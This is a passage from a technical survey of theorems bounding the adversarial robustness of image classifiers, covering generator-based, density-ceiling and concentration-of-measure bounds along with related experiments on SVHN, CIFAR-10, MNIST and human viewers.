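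Fawzi and colleagues showed that a suitable classifier can limit the attacker's advantage from this extra freedom to a factor of two. It is built from any classifier h, and it replaces each input x′ with the nearest image that g can produce before applying h. On the generator's own images, it gives the same answers as h. If an attacker moves a generated image x to x′, and y is the nearest generated image to x′, then y is at least as close to x′ as x is, because x is also a generated image. By the triangle inequality, y is therefore at most twice as far from x as x′ is. If the attack changed the answer, then h labels x and y differently, so the in-distribution robustness at x is at most twice the length of the attack. The new classifier may be much more complicated than h, and finding the nearest generated image is itself a difficult computation.

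The same method explains why one perturbation often fools several networks. Let two classifiers disagree on a fraction δ of the generated images, and suppose that no label's share under the first classifier, plus δ, exceeds 1/2. Then the probability that a single latent step of length at most t changes both answers is at least

1 − √(π/2)·exp(−t²/2) − 2δ.

The proof expands the set of latent vectors to which neither classifier gives label i, then removes the vectors on which they disagree. If both classifiers have ordinary error of at most 1%, they disagree on at most 2% of images, and with probability at least 0.79 some step of length 2 changes both answers. An attacker could in principle find such a step without access to either network, though the theorem gives no method for finding it.

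### Experiments on house numbers and small photographs

Fawzi and colleagues compared the limits with trained networks on SVHN, a collection of colour photographs of house numbers in which the task is to name the central digit. They trained a GAN with d = 100 on SVHN and measured how far generated images had to move before each of three classifiers changed its answer. The table gives the distance within which a classifier's answer changes for a quarter of the images, as a fraction of the norm of the latent vector or image.

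| | LeNet (2 layers) | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | Theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | 11% | 4.8% | 4.2% | |
| Latent space | 0.0061 | 0.0061 | 0.0066 | 0.016 |
| Images, in-distribution | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.36 |
| Images, unconstrained | 0.0039 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.36 |

The latent limit matches the formula for ten equal classes. Under that formula, a quarter of latent vectors lie within 0.158 of a different label, which is 1.6% of the typical norm of 10. The networks' robustness in latent space is about 40% of this limit, so the theorem accounts for much of their vulnerability there.

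The limit accounts for much less in image space. A perturbation with a third of the image's norm is not small, and the networks change their answers at a tenth of that distance or less. Much of the difference comes from ω, which describes the latent step that changes the image most. The step that reaches a different label may change the image far less. Fawzi and colleagues also had to estimate ω, by searching for the step that changes the image most from each of 100 random latent vectors. A search can miss that step, so 0.36 is an estimate and not a guaranteed limit. They suggested that more complex data would need larger latent spaces and so have lower limits.

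As the networks become more flexible, the ratio of in-distribution to unconstrained robustness falls from about 8 for LeNet to 2.2 for ResNet-101. The ResNet-101 ratio is close to the factor of two in the theorem, although the theorem does not imply that ordinary training will approach that factor.

The researchers also used a similar generator to test three classifiers on CIFAR-10: a VGG-type convolutional network, a Wide ResNet, and a Wide ResNet trained on attacked images. They again found altered images within the generator's range that changed the VGG network's answer.

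### Can a smooth generator leave a gap between classes?

All of this depends on the generator g being smooth, which also means that its images form a connected set. A continuous path joins any two latent vectors, and g turns it into a continuous path of images. If one end is a cat and the other a dog, the images in between cannot jump across a gap. In *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020) state a lemma that the support of a Lipschitz generator with normal latent vectors is connected. They think gaps between classes are likely in data such as handwritten digits, whose symbols people designed to be easy to tell apart.

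A generator can still approximate such data by placing only a few images in the gap. Tanielian and colleagues used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to bound how few. A direct calculation shows what this means for the robustness theorem. Suppose that two equally likely classes lie a distance D apart and that a fraction ρ of generated images falls between them. The latent regions of the two classes are then at least D/L apart, and applying the inequality to them gives

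ρ ≥ 2Φ(D/2L) − 1.

The right-hand side is also the theorem's bound for two equal classes at radius D/2. At that radius, the fraction of failures the theorem guarantees is no larger than the fraction of images in the gap. If 1% of generated images fall in the gap, L must be at least 40 times D, so a perturbation of 2L is at least 80 times the width of the gap.

Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, calculated the cost for two equally likely normal clusters, each with standard deviation σ in every direction. If the centres are a distance s apart, every Lipschitz generator that produces this distribution exactly has

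L ≥ σ·exp(s²/8σ²).

L is at least 90σ for centres 6σ apart, and at least about 268,000σ for centres 10σ apart. The robustness theorem still holds for such generators, but it only limits robustness to perturbations far larger than the distance between the clusters.

Fawzi and colleagues allow ω(0) to be positive, so their generator may jump. But a generator that jumps across a gap of width D maps some arbitrarily close latent vectors to images at least D apart. ω(t) is therefore at least D for every positive t, and the theorem gives no information about radii below D. They also prove a version for data that the generator only approximates. In that version, the limit on the average distance to a change of answer is larger by the Wasserstein distance between the real and generated distributions, which is the average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other.

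Realistic output is not evidence that L is small. Salmona and colleagues found that diffusion models, which turn noise into an image over many steps, can produce well-separated clusters even though their trained network has a relatively small Lipschitz constant. The complete generator applies that network many times, so a small change in the initial noise can become a large change in the image.

The reviewer who questioned the role of d also objected to the in-between images. Halfway between the latent vectors of two people's faces, a smooth generator produces a plausible face that belongs to neither person. A classifier that must name one of the two has no good answer, and a slight change to the image can switch its choice. The reviewer argued that this differs from the vulnerability of networks trained on real data in separate clusters. Drawing a boundary somewhere between the two people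 gives these images deterministic labels, but people would find the images near the boundary ambiguous. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) later avoided the problem by using a separate generator for each class. Its bound allows gaps between classes, but it applies only to classifiers that already make some errors.

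### What the theorem implies about people

Human vision also assigns labels to images, so the theorem applies to it. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that either small perturbations can fool people too, or natural images do not come from a smooth generator with a large latent space. They added that people might already be as robust as the bound allows, if the bound for natural images is large. They also noted that a perturbation with a small norm might still be easy to see, because the theorem bounds only its norm.

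There is some evidence that adversarial images can fool people. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reported that images made to fool neural networks biased viewers towards the class the attacker had chosen. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues also found that such images influence people.

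Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found much larger effects in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They showed 119 people altered photographs for a fifth of a second each and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. The perturbations had a Euclidean norm of at most 30, while two typical photographs in the collection were about 130 apart. When an ordinary network guided the perturbations, people's answers barely changed. When a network trained to resist attacks guided them, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. In a separate test, the researchers picked a category in advance, and people chose it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

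These results favour the first alternative at a radius of about a quarter of the distance between typical photographs. That is ten times the radius at which Gaziv and colleagues had trained the guiding network to resist attacks, so the results don't show what happens at the much smaller radii common in work on defences. They also don't rule out the second alternative, since people could be vulnerable even if natural images have no smooth generator. These viewers are also hard to describe as fooled. If human judgement defines the correct label, then the correct label for a photograph of a dog becomes "bird" when it is altered so that most people see a bird, and a classifier that answers "bird" is correct.

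## September 2018: classes spread over a sphere or a cube

The February theorem requires a smooth generator, and nobody knows whether natural images have one. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) drops the generator and assumes only that no class in the data concentrates too much of its probability in too little space. Its theorems cover every classifier, including a perfect one.

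### The density ceiling and the classifier's share

The density ceiling U_c of a class c is the highest value (strictly, the supremum) of its probability density. The unit cube [0,1]ⁿ, which holds all images with n pixel values between 0 and 1, has volume 1. A class spread evenly over the whole cube therefore has U_c = 1, and a class spread evenly over a region of volume v has U_c = 1/v. Spreading it unevenly over the same region raises U_c, so 1/v is the lowest possible value for a class confined to volume v.

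The share f_c is the fraction of the space that the classifier labels c. It depends on the classifier, not the data. A classifier has to label even regions where no inputs occur, so it can give a large share to a class that occupies almost no space.

The theorems use the corrupted-instance definition of failure, so they bound robust error directly. (Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues list the result under the prediction-change definition, but the original compares the altered input's label with the class of x.)

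### The proof on the sphere

Suppose all classes lie on the unit sphere in n dimensions, with distance measured along the surface (geodesic distance). Shafahi and colleagues write V_c for the upper bound on the density of class c relative to the uniform density.

Take a class c whose share f_c is at most 1/2. Every point with some other label belongs to a set that covers at least half of the sphere. By the isoperimetric inequality, the ε-expansion of this set is at least as large as that of a hemisphere, which covers at least

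1 − √(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

of the sphere. An input from class c is safe only if it lies outside the expansion, because any point inside has a differently labelled point within reach. The safe region therefore covers at most √(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere.

A small region could still hold most of the class if the density there were high enough, and this is where the ceiling comes in. The probability of a region is at most its size multiplied by V_c. So a random input from class c fails with probability at least

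1 − V_c·√(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

Suppose two classes each fill a hemisphere evenly, so V_c = 2. In 500 dimensions, the bound is 90% at ε = 0.1 and 99.99% at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.2, the bound stays above zero until V_c reaches about 34,000, so a class can occupy only a tiny part of the sphere and still be vulnerable. The same bound holds for Euclidean distance and for the largest change to any coordinate, because neither exceeds the geodesic distance.

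The condition f_c ≤ 1/2 is necessary because a classifier that labels everything c never fails on class c. The shares f_c add up to 1, so at most one class can have a share above 1/2, and the theorem applies to all the others. If the bound is b for each class it applies to, the overall robust error is at least 0.9b with ten equally likely classes and at least b/2 with two. In the two-class case, a constant classifier has a robust error of exactly 1/2.

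### From the sphere to the cube

Images lie in a cube rather than on a sphere, and in the cube no simple shape has the smallest expansion for every volume and radius. Shafahi and colleagues therefore turned normal variables into uniform ones. They took a list z of n independent standard normal variables and applied Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function, to each, which gives a uniformly random point in the cube. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40, so a step of length t in z moves the point by at most 0.40t.

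This is a smooth generator in the sense of the February theorem, with L = 1/√(2π), except that here its smoothness is a fact and not an assumption about images. Two points of the cube are at most ε apart whenever their normal counterparts are at most √(2π)·ε apart. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then shows that a set of volume Φ(α) has an ε-expansion of volume at least

Φ(α + √(2π)·ε).

For a set that fills at least half of the cube, α is at least 0. The rest of the argument is the same as on the sphere, and an input from a class with f_c ≤ 1/2 fails with probability at least 1 − U_c·(1 − Φ(√(2π)·ε)). A standard estimate for the tail of the normal distribution, 1 − Φ(x) ≤ exp(−x²/2)/(√(2π)·x), gives the simpler bound

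1 − U_c·exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

for Euclidean distance, also called the ℓ2 metric.

This formula has appeared in print with 2π in place of π in the exponent, which does not follow from the paper's own lemma. The error comes from an appendix formula for the normal tail that has exp(−t²) where the normal density has exp(−t²/2). The 2π version is also false. If one class consists of the points whose coordinates average less than 1/2, then in very high dimension its expansion at ε = 2 misses about 2 parts in 10¹² of the cube, twice what the 2π version allows. The University of Maryland's web summary of the work, *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), has the right exponent but omits ε from the denominator. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues noted the typo in the printed theorem in 2026 and give the form used here.

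With U_c = 1 and ε = 1, the bound is 1 − 0.0432/6.283 ≈ 0.993. A class can only have U_c = 1 if it fills the whole cube evenly, so any second class would overlap with it and labels would not be deterministic. Deterministic labels lower the bound only slightly, though. At the same ε, the bound is 0.986 for two classes that each fill half of the cube evenly (U_c = 2) and 0.931 for ten classes that each fill a tenth (U_c = 10).

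### What dimension changes

If the cube is split into two classes at x₁ = 1/2, the first pixel value alone decides the label, and every line parallel to the first axis repeats the interval example. The true labelling again has a robust error of 2ε, and no classifier does better for ε up to 1/4, in any number of dimensions.

| Radius ε | Bound from the theorem, U_c = 2 | Robust error of the true labelling |
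|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.198 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.469 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.790 | 1 |

The table uses the form of the bound that contains Φ. It is almost exact for small radii, so no general theorem about evenly filled halves of the cube could be much stronger there. (The formula without ε in the denominator would give 0.69 at ε = 0.1, more than three times the true value.)

So dimension doesn't increase the robust error at a given radius, but it does make that radius smaller relative to distances in the cube. The longest distance, between opposite corners, is √n, and two random points are typically about √(n/6) apart. With n = 1, a perturbation of 0.25 is a quarter of the longest distance. A small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 3,072, and 0.25 is less than half a percent of the longest distance.

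### How evenly a class must fill the cube

The theorem is informative only if U_c is not too large, and in high dimension U_c can easily be very large. Suppose a class fills a box in which every pixel value ranges over an interval of length s. Its volume is sⁿ, so U_c = s⁻ⁿ. The table below gives the largest U_c for which the ℓ2 bound is above zero, and the side length s this requires in 3,072 dimensions.

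| Radius ε | Typical change per colour value, ε/√n | Bound is above zero if U_c is below | Box side must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.009 | 6.9 | 0.9994 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 145 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.036 | 3.6 million | 0.995 |
| 5 | 0.090 | 4 × 10³⁵ | 0.974 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 2 × 10¹³⁸ | 0.90 |

Even at ε = 10, where the theorem allows an astronomically high density, every colour value in a class of dog photographs would have to vary over 90% of its range independently of all the others. At ε = 0.5, the required share rises to 99.94%. Real classes are much less spread out because neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, and measurements by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues put the bound below zero for the image classes they studied.

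Shafahi and colleagues used ε = 10 in their illustration, on larger images. If the change per pixel value is held at δ, so that ε = δ√n, then for large n the box side only has to exceed about exp(−πδ²), which does not depend on n and is 0.97 for δ = 0.1. If ε is instead held at 10 and the image grows to 224 × 224 pixels, with 150,528 values, the side has to exceed 0.998.

A robust classifier may not exist even when the theorem's bound is vacuous. Suppose one class is spread evenly over the box where every value is between 0 and 0.9, another is spread evenly over the box where every value is between 0.1 and 1, and both are equally likely. In 3,072 dimensions, the overlap is about 1 part in 10¹⁵⁷ of either box, and assigning it to one class makes the labels deterministic. For these classes, the bound is vacuous until ε reaches about 10.1. But adding 0.1 to every value maps the first box onto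 the second and moves each input a distance of only 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54. At any radius of at least 2.78, the perturbation balls around an input and its shifted copy both contain the midpoint between them, so every classifier has a robust error of at least about 1/2.

At ε = 2, however, a classifier that checks whether the average value is above 1/2 has a robust error of about 0.15%. Robust error rises from nearly 0 to 1/2 when ε reaches half the distance between the paired inputs, and U_c provides no information about that threshold.

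### Largest change to any pixel

Much work on defences limits attacks by the ℓ∞ metric, which measures the largest change to any one value. The theorem gives the same bound for this metric as for ℓ2, even though an ℓ∞ attacker can reach everything that an ℓ2 attacker with the same ε can reach. In high dimension the ℓ∞ attacker can reach far more, since changing every value by ε gives a change of ℓ2 length ε√n.

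This makes the bound weak for ℓ∞, where only ε below 1 is of interest, because at ε = 1 an attacker can turn any image into any other. Even at ε = 1, the bound is above zero only for U_c below 145. For an ℓ2 attacker in 3,072 dimensions, by contrast, the radius can go up to 55.

The cube split at x₁ = 1/2 shows that a better proof could not remove the weakness. An ℓ∞ attacker may change all n values, but only a change to x₁ can move a point across the split, so the robust error of the true labelling is still 2ε. At the common radius of 8/255, that is about 6% in any dimension. Shafahi and colleagues note that some sets expand about as slowly as their ℓ∞ bound allows, and conclude that the existence of adversarial examples in the cube is inherently harder to prove for this metric.

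They get more out of the theorem by using the actual share f_c instead of the limit of 1/2. If α is the value at which Φ(α) = 1 − f_c, the failure probability is at least

1 − U_c·(1 − Φ(α + √(2π)·ε)).

ImageNet, a collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, so any classifier must assign at least one of them 1/1,000 of the cube or less. Suppose a class evenly fills a thousandth of the cube and the classifier assigns it exactly that region. The bound is then about 23% at ε = 8/255 and 58% at ε = 0.1. Small regions have much of their volume near their boundary, as in the February theorem, where the bound was stronger for ten classes than for two.

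### Changing a few pixels completely

Another kind of attacker may replace a few pixel values with anything between 0 and 1. The ℓ0 distance counts how many values differ. The step from normal variables to the cube is no help here, because a tiny shift of every value counts as n changes. Shafahi and colleagues instead adapted a method of the mathematician Michel Talagrand, which proves by induction on the dimension that a set A has an ε-expansion of volume at least 1 − exp(−ε²/n)/vol(A). If A fills at least half of the cube, dividing by vol(A) at most doubles the exponential term. An input from a class with f_c ≤ 1/2 therefore fails with probability at least

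1 − 2U_c·exp(−ε²/n).

For two classes that each fill half of a cube with 3,072 dimensions, the bound reaches 95% when the attacker may change 117 values, or 3.8% of them. With 150,528 dimensions, the attacker must be allowed to change 813 values, or 0.5%. The required number of changes grows only with the square root of the number of dimensions, so the required fraction of the image shrinks.

A majority rule shows how close the theorem's bound is to the best possible. The rule labels an image by whether more than half of its values exceed 1/2. For a random point in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values above 1/2 is within about 54 of an even split 95% of the time. Changing about 55 values is therefore enough to switch the correct label of 95% of inputs, which is roughly half the number of changes the theorem allows for. The cube split at x₁ = 1/2 is far more fragile, since changing one value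 is always enough to switch the label.

This bound is also weak when the classes lie in small boxes. With s = 0.9 and n = 3,072, the bound is above zero only if the attacker may change about a third of all values. Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, consider two classes in small boxes around opposite corners of the domain. The boxes differ in every coordinate, so a classifier that picks the box reachable by changing the fewest pixels stays correct until the attacker has changed half of the image.

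### When zero is impossible

All of these bounds concern a typical input. To rule out a robust error of exactly zero, it is enough that a few inputs fail, and Shafahi and colleagues prove a separate theorem for this. Let a class have a share f_c below 1/2. In the ℓ2 metric, some input of that class fails at radius ε if the support of the class has volume at least

½·exp(−πε²).

The proof expands the class instead of its complement. Under this condition, the ε-expansion of the class's support, which is the set of points within ε of it, fills at least half of the cube. The classifier assigns label c to less than half of the cube, so it must give some point in the expansion a different label.

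The condition does not involve U_c, so a class can satisfy it even if a dense spot makes U_c infinite, as long as the rest of the class's support has enough volume. Such a class is not safe as a whole, though the dense spot may be.

For evenly filled boxes, however, the two theorems give nearly the same result. At ε = 10 in 3,072 dimensions, the side must again be about 0.90. Shafahi and colleagues note that a side of only e^(−π) ≈ 0.043 is enough at ε = √n, but that this radius is not small. It equals the distance between opposite corners of the cube, so an attacker can reach every point and any classifier that uses two labels fails somewhere.

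### Enlarged digits

In practice, classifiers for large images are easier to fool than classifiers for small ones, and the bounds might seem to explain this. Shafahi and colleagues tested whether the number of pixels itself matters by enlarging the images in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 pixels per image. They replaced each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels, so with b = 2 the images have 56 × 56 pixels and show the same digits.

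They proved that enlarging the digits by a factor of b only rescales the best attainable robustness. If every classifier for the original digits fails with probability at least p at ℓ2 radius ε, then every classifier for the enlarged digits fails with probability at least p at radius bε, and the converse holds.

For one direction, any classifier for enlarged digits can also classify original digits if they are enlarged first. By assumption, this combined classifier fails at radius ε. Enlarging a perturbation repeats each of its values b² times, which multiplies its length by b, so the classifier for enlarged digits fails at radius bε.

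For the other direction, any classifier for the original digits can be used on enlarged ones by averaging each block. Averaging shrinks every perturbation by a factor of at least b, so an attacker gains nothing from having b² times as many pixels or from being able to make pixels within a block differ.

Shafahi and colleagues explain the result by saying that the ceiling U_c rises with b just fast enough to cancel the effect of the larger radius. Strictly, U_c is infinite for every b above 1, because images made of uniform blocks occupy zero volume among all images of that size. The proof by enlarging and averaging does not depend on U_c.

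In the experiments, classifiers with ordinary training were much easier to fool on enlarged digits than on the originals, which the theorem shows to be a fault of training. After adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, the curve of failures against radius doubled in width each time the image's sides doubled, from 28 × 28 pixels to 56 × 56 and then to 112 × 112. The failure rate also rose abruptly around a critical radius, as it does in the bounds. Shafahi and colleagues thought it reasonable to suspect that these classifiers were near the fundamental limit.

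The doubling is weak evidence for that. A training method that reached only half the best possible radius at every size would produce the same doubling. The theorem gives only the ratio between the limits at different sizes, not their values.

In 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank detailed photographs instead of enlarging small ones. They measured the distortion an attack needs to succeed on 90% of the images that a network otherwise classifies correctly. On 30 classes of food photographs, attacks on their most robust network needed an ℓ2 perturbation of about 2.0 at 64 × 64 pixels and 5.2 at 400 × 400. Enlarging the images without adding detail would have raised the 2.0 to 12.3, so the networks were more fragile relative to image size at high resolution, even after adversarial training.

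The averaging argument suggests that this, too, comes from training. A classifier could always shrink a detailed photograph by averaging its pixels and then apply the best classifier for small photographs, so extra detail cannot lower the best attainable robustness relative to image size. This holds exactly for block averaging, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank their images by bilinear interpolation, which weights pixels differently.

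### Digits against photographs

Shafahi and colleagues then compared two ten-class datasets of almost equal dimension. One contained digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels (3,136 values per image), and the other was CIFAR-10, which contains photographs (3,072 values per image). The CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training.

The paper proposes that photographs are harder to defend than digits because they are more complex. Digits vary in a few simple ways, so their classes are tightly packed and U_c is large. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are less strongly correlated, which should spread the classes out and lower U_c. On this account, a dataset's complexity matters more than its dimension in making it hard to defend.

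The comparison rules out the number of pixels as the cause, but it doesn't show that U_c is the cause. Nobody measured U_c for either dataset, and a lower U_c matters to the theorem only if it is low enough to make the bound positive. Digits and photographs also differ in how far apart the classes are and in how hard they are to learn from a limited number of examples, and either difference could produce the same curves.

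### Ways around the theorems

Shafahi and colleagues discuss several ways in which a classifier might escape these limits. The most important is that the density may be extremely high. Images may lie on a low-dimensional surface inside the cube, in which case U_c is infinite and the bounds are vacuous. They reply that the theorems remain relevant, "at least in theory", because an attacker can first add random noise of up to ε₁ to each pixel, which gives the data positive volume, and then look for adversarial examples of the noisy images.

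This works only if the noise is very large. If the images vary in only ten directions, noise of up to ε₁ either way fills a region 2ε₁ wide in each of the other 3,062 directions. For the bound to be above zero at a further radius of 10, ε₁ must be about 0.45, which would obscure the picture.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) gives an example where the density is unbounded and a robust classifier exists. One class lies within distance 0.1 of a point P on the sphere, and its density rises so steeply towards P that all distances between 0 and 0.1 are equally likely. The other class is uniform over the rest of the sphere. On the inner class, a flat cut between the two fails only for points within ε of the edge, which make up 10% of that class at ε = 0.01. In 500 dimensions, almost none of the outer class is near the cut. This does not contradict the sphere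 theorem, which requires a bounded density.

A classifier might also answer "I don't know" on much of the cube, so that its classes' shares no longer add up to 1. Shafahi and colleagues point out that an attacker could still do damage by pushing images into the "don't know" region, but refusing to answer may be much less harmful than answering wrongly. Tramèr (2021) gives a stronger reply in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. He counts a refusal as a failure only when the input is unaltered, and shows that even under this rule, the option to refuse at most doubles the attack radius a classifier can withstand.

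His proof turns any classifier that may refuse into one that always answers. When the original refuses an input, the new classifier searches within ε/2 for a point that the original labels, and copies that label. Suppose the original is robust at x up to radius ε, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2. The search must succeed, because x is within range and has a label. Any point it finds is within ε of x, so its label is correct. The search may be far too slow to use, but the impossibility theorems apply to slow classifiers too. Any lower bound on robust error at radius ε/2 therefore also holds at radius ε for classifiers that may refuse.

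The factor of two does occur, for example when the cube is split at x₁ = 1/2. A classifier that refuses every input within ε/2 of the cut fails on exactly those inputs, a fraction ε of the cube, because an attacker with radius ε cannot move any other input across the refused band. Without the option to refuse, the lowest robust error is 2ε.

Adversarial examples may exist but be too hard to find, and Shafahi and colleagues accept that this could prevent attacks in practice. A month later, *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) showed that computational hardness does not prevent such attacks when the coordinates of the input are independent, as they are for a point drawn uniformly from the cube. If the classifier already has a constant error rate, a polynomial-time attack finds adversarial examples by changing on the order of √n coordinates, the same order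 as in the ℓ0 theorem.

For other data, computational hardness can help the defender. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, constructed a learning task in which an attacker with unlimited computing power succeeds, but a polynomial-time attacker would have to break standard cryptographic assumptions to do so. The task's robust error is still high by the usual definition, which counts every adversarial example that exists, whether or not an attacker finds it.

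Shafahi and colleagues call their title question, whether adversarial examples are inevitable, "ill-posed". Every classification problem has some limit that no classifier can beat, but the limit depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and the metric. For the split cube at small radii, it is 2ε for an attacker restricted in ℓ2 or ℓ∞, ε if the classifier may refuse to answer, and 1/2 for an attacker who may rewrite a single pixel.

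## Late 2018: every concentrated distribution

The proofs of the 2018 theorems on spheres, smooth generators and cubes all expand a set of inputs by the perturbation radius, then use an isoperimetric inequality specific to that space to show that the expanded set is large. In September 2018, Mahloujifar and colleagues showed that the same argument works in any space where large sets expand quickly.

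### The concentration function

Take a distribution and a metric, and consider every set that holds at least half of the probability. The concentration function α(b) is the largest probability that the b-expansion of such a set can miss:

α(b) = 1 − (the smallest probability of the b-expansion of any set with probability at least ½).

(Strictly, "smallest" means the infimum.) On the unit sphere in 500 dimensions, for example, α(0.1) is at most 4.1%.

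A normal Lévy family is a sequence of spaces, one for each dimension n, whose concentration functions satisfy

α(b) ≤ k₁·exp(−k₂·b²·n)

with the same constants k₁ and k₂ for every n. The name honours Paul Lévy, who noticed this behaviour on the sphere. Mahloujifar and colleagues list these examples:

- the unit sphere, with Euclidean distance or distance along the surface
- the normal distribution, scaled so that a typical point has length 1
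- the unit cube and the unit ball, with distances scaled so that the longest is 1
- every distribution with independent coordinates, where distance is the fraction of coordinates that differ
- the orderings of n items, where distance is the fraction of positions that differ
- the rotations of n-dimensional space.

For several of these spaces, an upper bound on α is enough, even if we don't know which set has the smallest expansion. Mathematicians have many ways to prove such a bound.

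### Expanding the error region twice

The theorem uses the error-region definition, in which an attacker succeeds by reaching any input the classifier mislabels. Let E be the set of mislabelled inputs and μ its probability. If μ is greater than α(b₁), then the inputs within b₁ of E together have probability above one half.

To see why, suppose they had probability one half or less. Then the set S of inputs farther than b₁ from E would have probability at least one half, so the inputs outside its b₁-expansion would have probability at most α(b₁). Since α(b₁) is less than μ, the expansion would contain at least one point of E. That point would lie within b₁ of a point of S, which is impossible because every point of S is farther than b₁ from E.

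After this expansion, the set holds more than half of the probability, so the definition of α applies to it. Expanding it by a further b₂ leaves out at most α(b₂) of the probability. An attacker with radius b₁ + b₂ therefore succeeds with probability at least 1 − α(b₂).

In a normal Lévy family, an attacker reaches an error from a fraction 1 − γ of inputs once the radius exceeds

√(ln(k₁/μ)/(k₂n)) + √(ln(k₁/γ)/(k₂n)).

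The printed theorem puts both logarithms under one square root, which gives a smaller radius than the proof supports. If typical distances are about 1, the radius shrinks like 1/√n. If distance is the number of coordinates changed, typical distances are of order n and the radius is of order √n.

### Bit strings

The Boolean cube is the set of all n-bit strings. Diochnos and colleagues had studied it earlier in 2018, assuming that all strings are equally likely and measuring a perturbation by the number of bits it flips. In this setting, the set with the smallest expansion is known to be a Hamming ball, which consists of all strings within a certain number of flips of a central string.

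A Hamming ball centred on the all-zeros string contains every string with at most k ones. In a random string of 10,000 bits, the number of ones is approximately normal, with mean 5,000 and standard deviation 50. Suppose a classifier mislabels exactly the strings with at most about 4,884 ones, which make up 1% of the total. About 116 bit flips are enough to turn any string with at most 5,000 ones, or half of all strings, into one the classifier mislabels. About 116 more flips extend this to strings with up to 5,116 ones, or 99% of all strings. Any other error region of the same size is at least as easy to reach.

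For large n, an attacker raises the error from μ to μ′ with about √n·(Φ⁻¹(μ′) − Φ⁻¹(μ))/2 flips.

| Bits | Flips from 1% error to 50% | Flips from 1% error to 99% | Share of bits flipped for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37 | 74 | 7.4% |
| 10,000 | 116 | 233 | 2.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,163 | 2,326 | 0.23% |

Reducing the error rate doesn't help much unless it becomes exponentially small. At 10,000 bits, a classifier that is wrong on one string in a million still has an error within 238 flips of half of all strings. But if it mislabels only one string, its error rate is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and reaching that string from a typical starting point takes about 5,000 flips. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore require the error rate to shrink more slowly than exponentially in n.

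### What the general theorem loses

The general theorem gives larger radii than an isoperimetric inequality does. On the sphere in 500 dimensions, they are about a fifth larger. The theorem's two-step argument shows that a 1% error rate grows to 50% within a distance of 0.125 and to 99% within 0.250. The isoperimetric comparison with a spherical cap reduces these distances to 0.104 and 0.208.

The loss is greater when we know only that the coordinates are independent. Talagrand's inequality, which Shafahi and colleagues adapted for attacks on a few pixels, gives α(b) ≤ 2·exp(−b²/n) for b changed coordinates. With 10,000 coordinates and a 1% error rate, the two steps take about 230 changes each, or 460 in total. Applying the inequality directly to the error region, without stopping at one half, takes 303 changes. The exact number for bits is 233, but Talagrand's inequality allows each coordinate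 to have any distribution, and the distributions can differ.

The argument does not require E to be a set of errors, and Mahloujifar and colleagues also applied it to training data. A training set of 10,000 independent examples is a point in a space with 10,000 coordinates. If 1% of training sets lead a deterministic learning algorithm to a bad classifier, an attacker can raise that share to 99% by replacing at most 303 examples in each set with other correctly labelled ones.

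### Whole distributions and single classes

The two-step theorem needs a non-zero starting error, so it places no limit on a perfect classifier. Concentration can still limit perfect classifiers under the corrupted-instance definition, by the argument that Shafahi and colleagues used on the sphere. Suppose there are two equally likely classes. Any classifier gives at least one of the two labels to no more than half of the inputs, so the b-expansion of the remaining inputs misses at most α(b). The classifier's robust error is therefore at least

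½ − α(b).

On the 10,000-bit cube, no classifier for two equally likely classes can have robust error below 49% when an attacker may flip 116 bits. Mahloujifar and colleagues give a related argument in an appendix, using the prediction-change definition.

So if the data as a whole are concentrated, zero robust error is impossible even with deterministic labels. But this assumption implies that the classes are close together. On the concentric spheres from January 2018, the inner sphere holds half of the probability, and expanding it by less than 0.3 doesn't reach the outer sphere, so α(b) is ½ for every b below 0.3 and the bound is zero. Each sphere is highly concentrated on its own, which is why the spheres theorem is about errors on one sphere at a time.

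### Dohmatob's theorem

Dohmatob (2019), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, generalized this class-by-class approach into a theorem. The paper first appeared in October 2018 and was published as *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness*. It assumes that the distribution P of each class satisfies Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality, which relates two ways of comparing P with another distribution ν.

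One is the relative entropy KL(ν‖P), the average under ν of the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities. The other is the Wasserstein-2 distance W₂(ν, P), the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn P into ν. The inequality is

W₂(ν, P) ≤ σ·√(2·KL(ν‖P)) for every ν.

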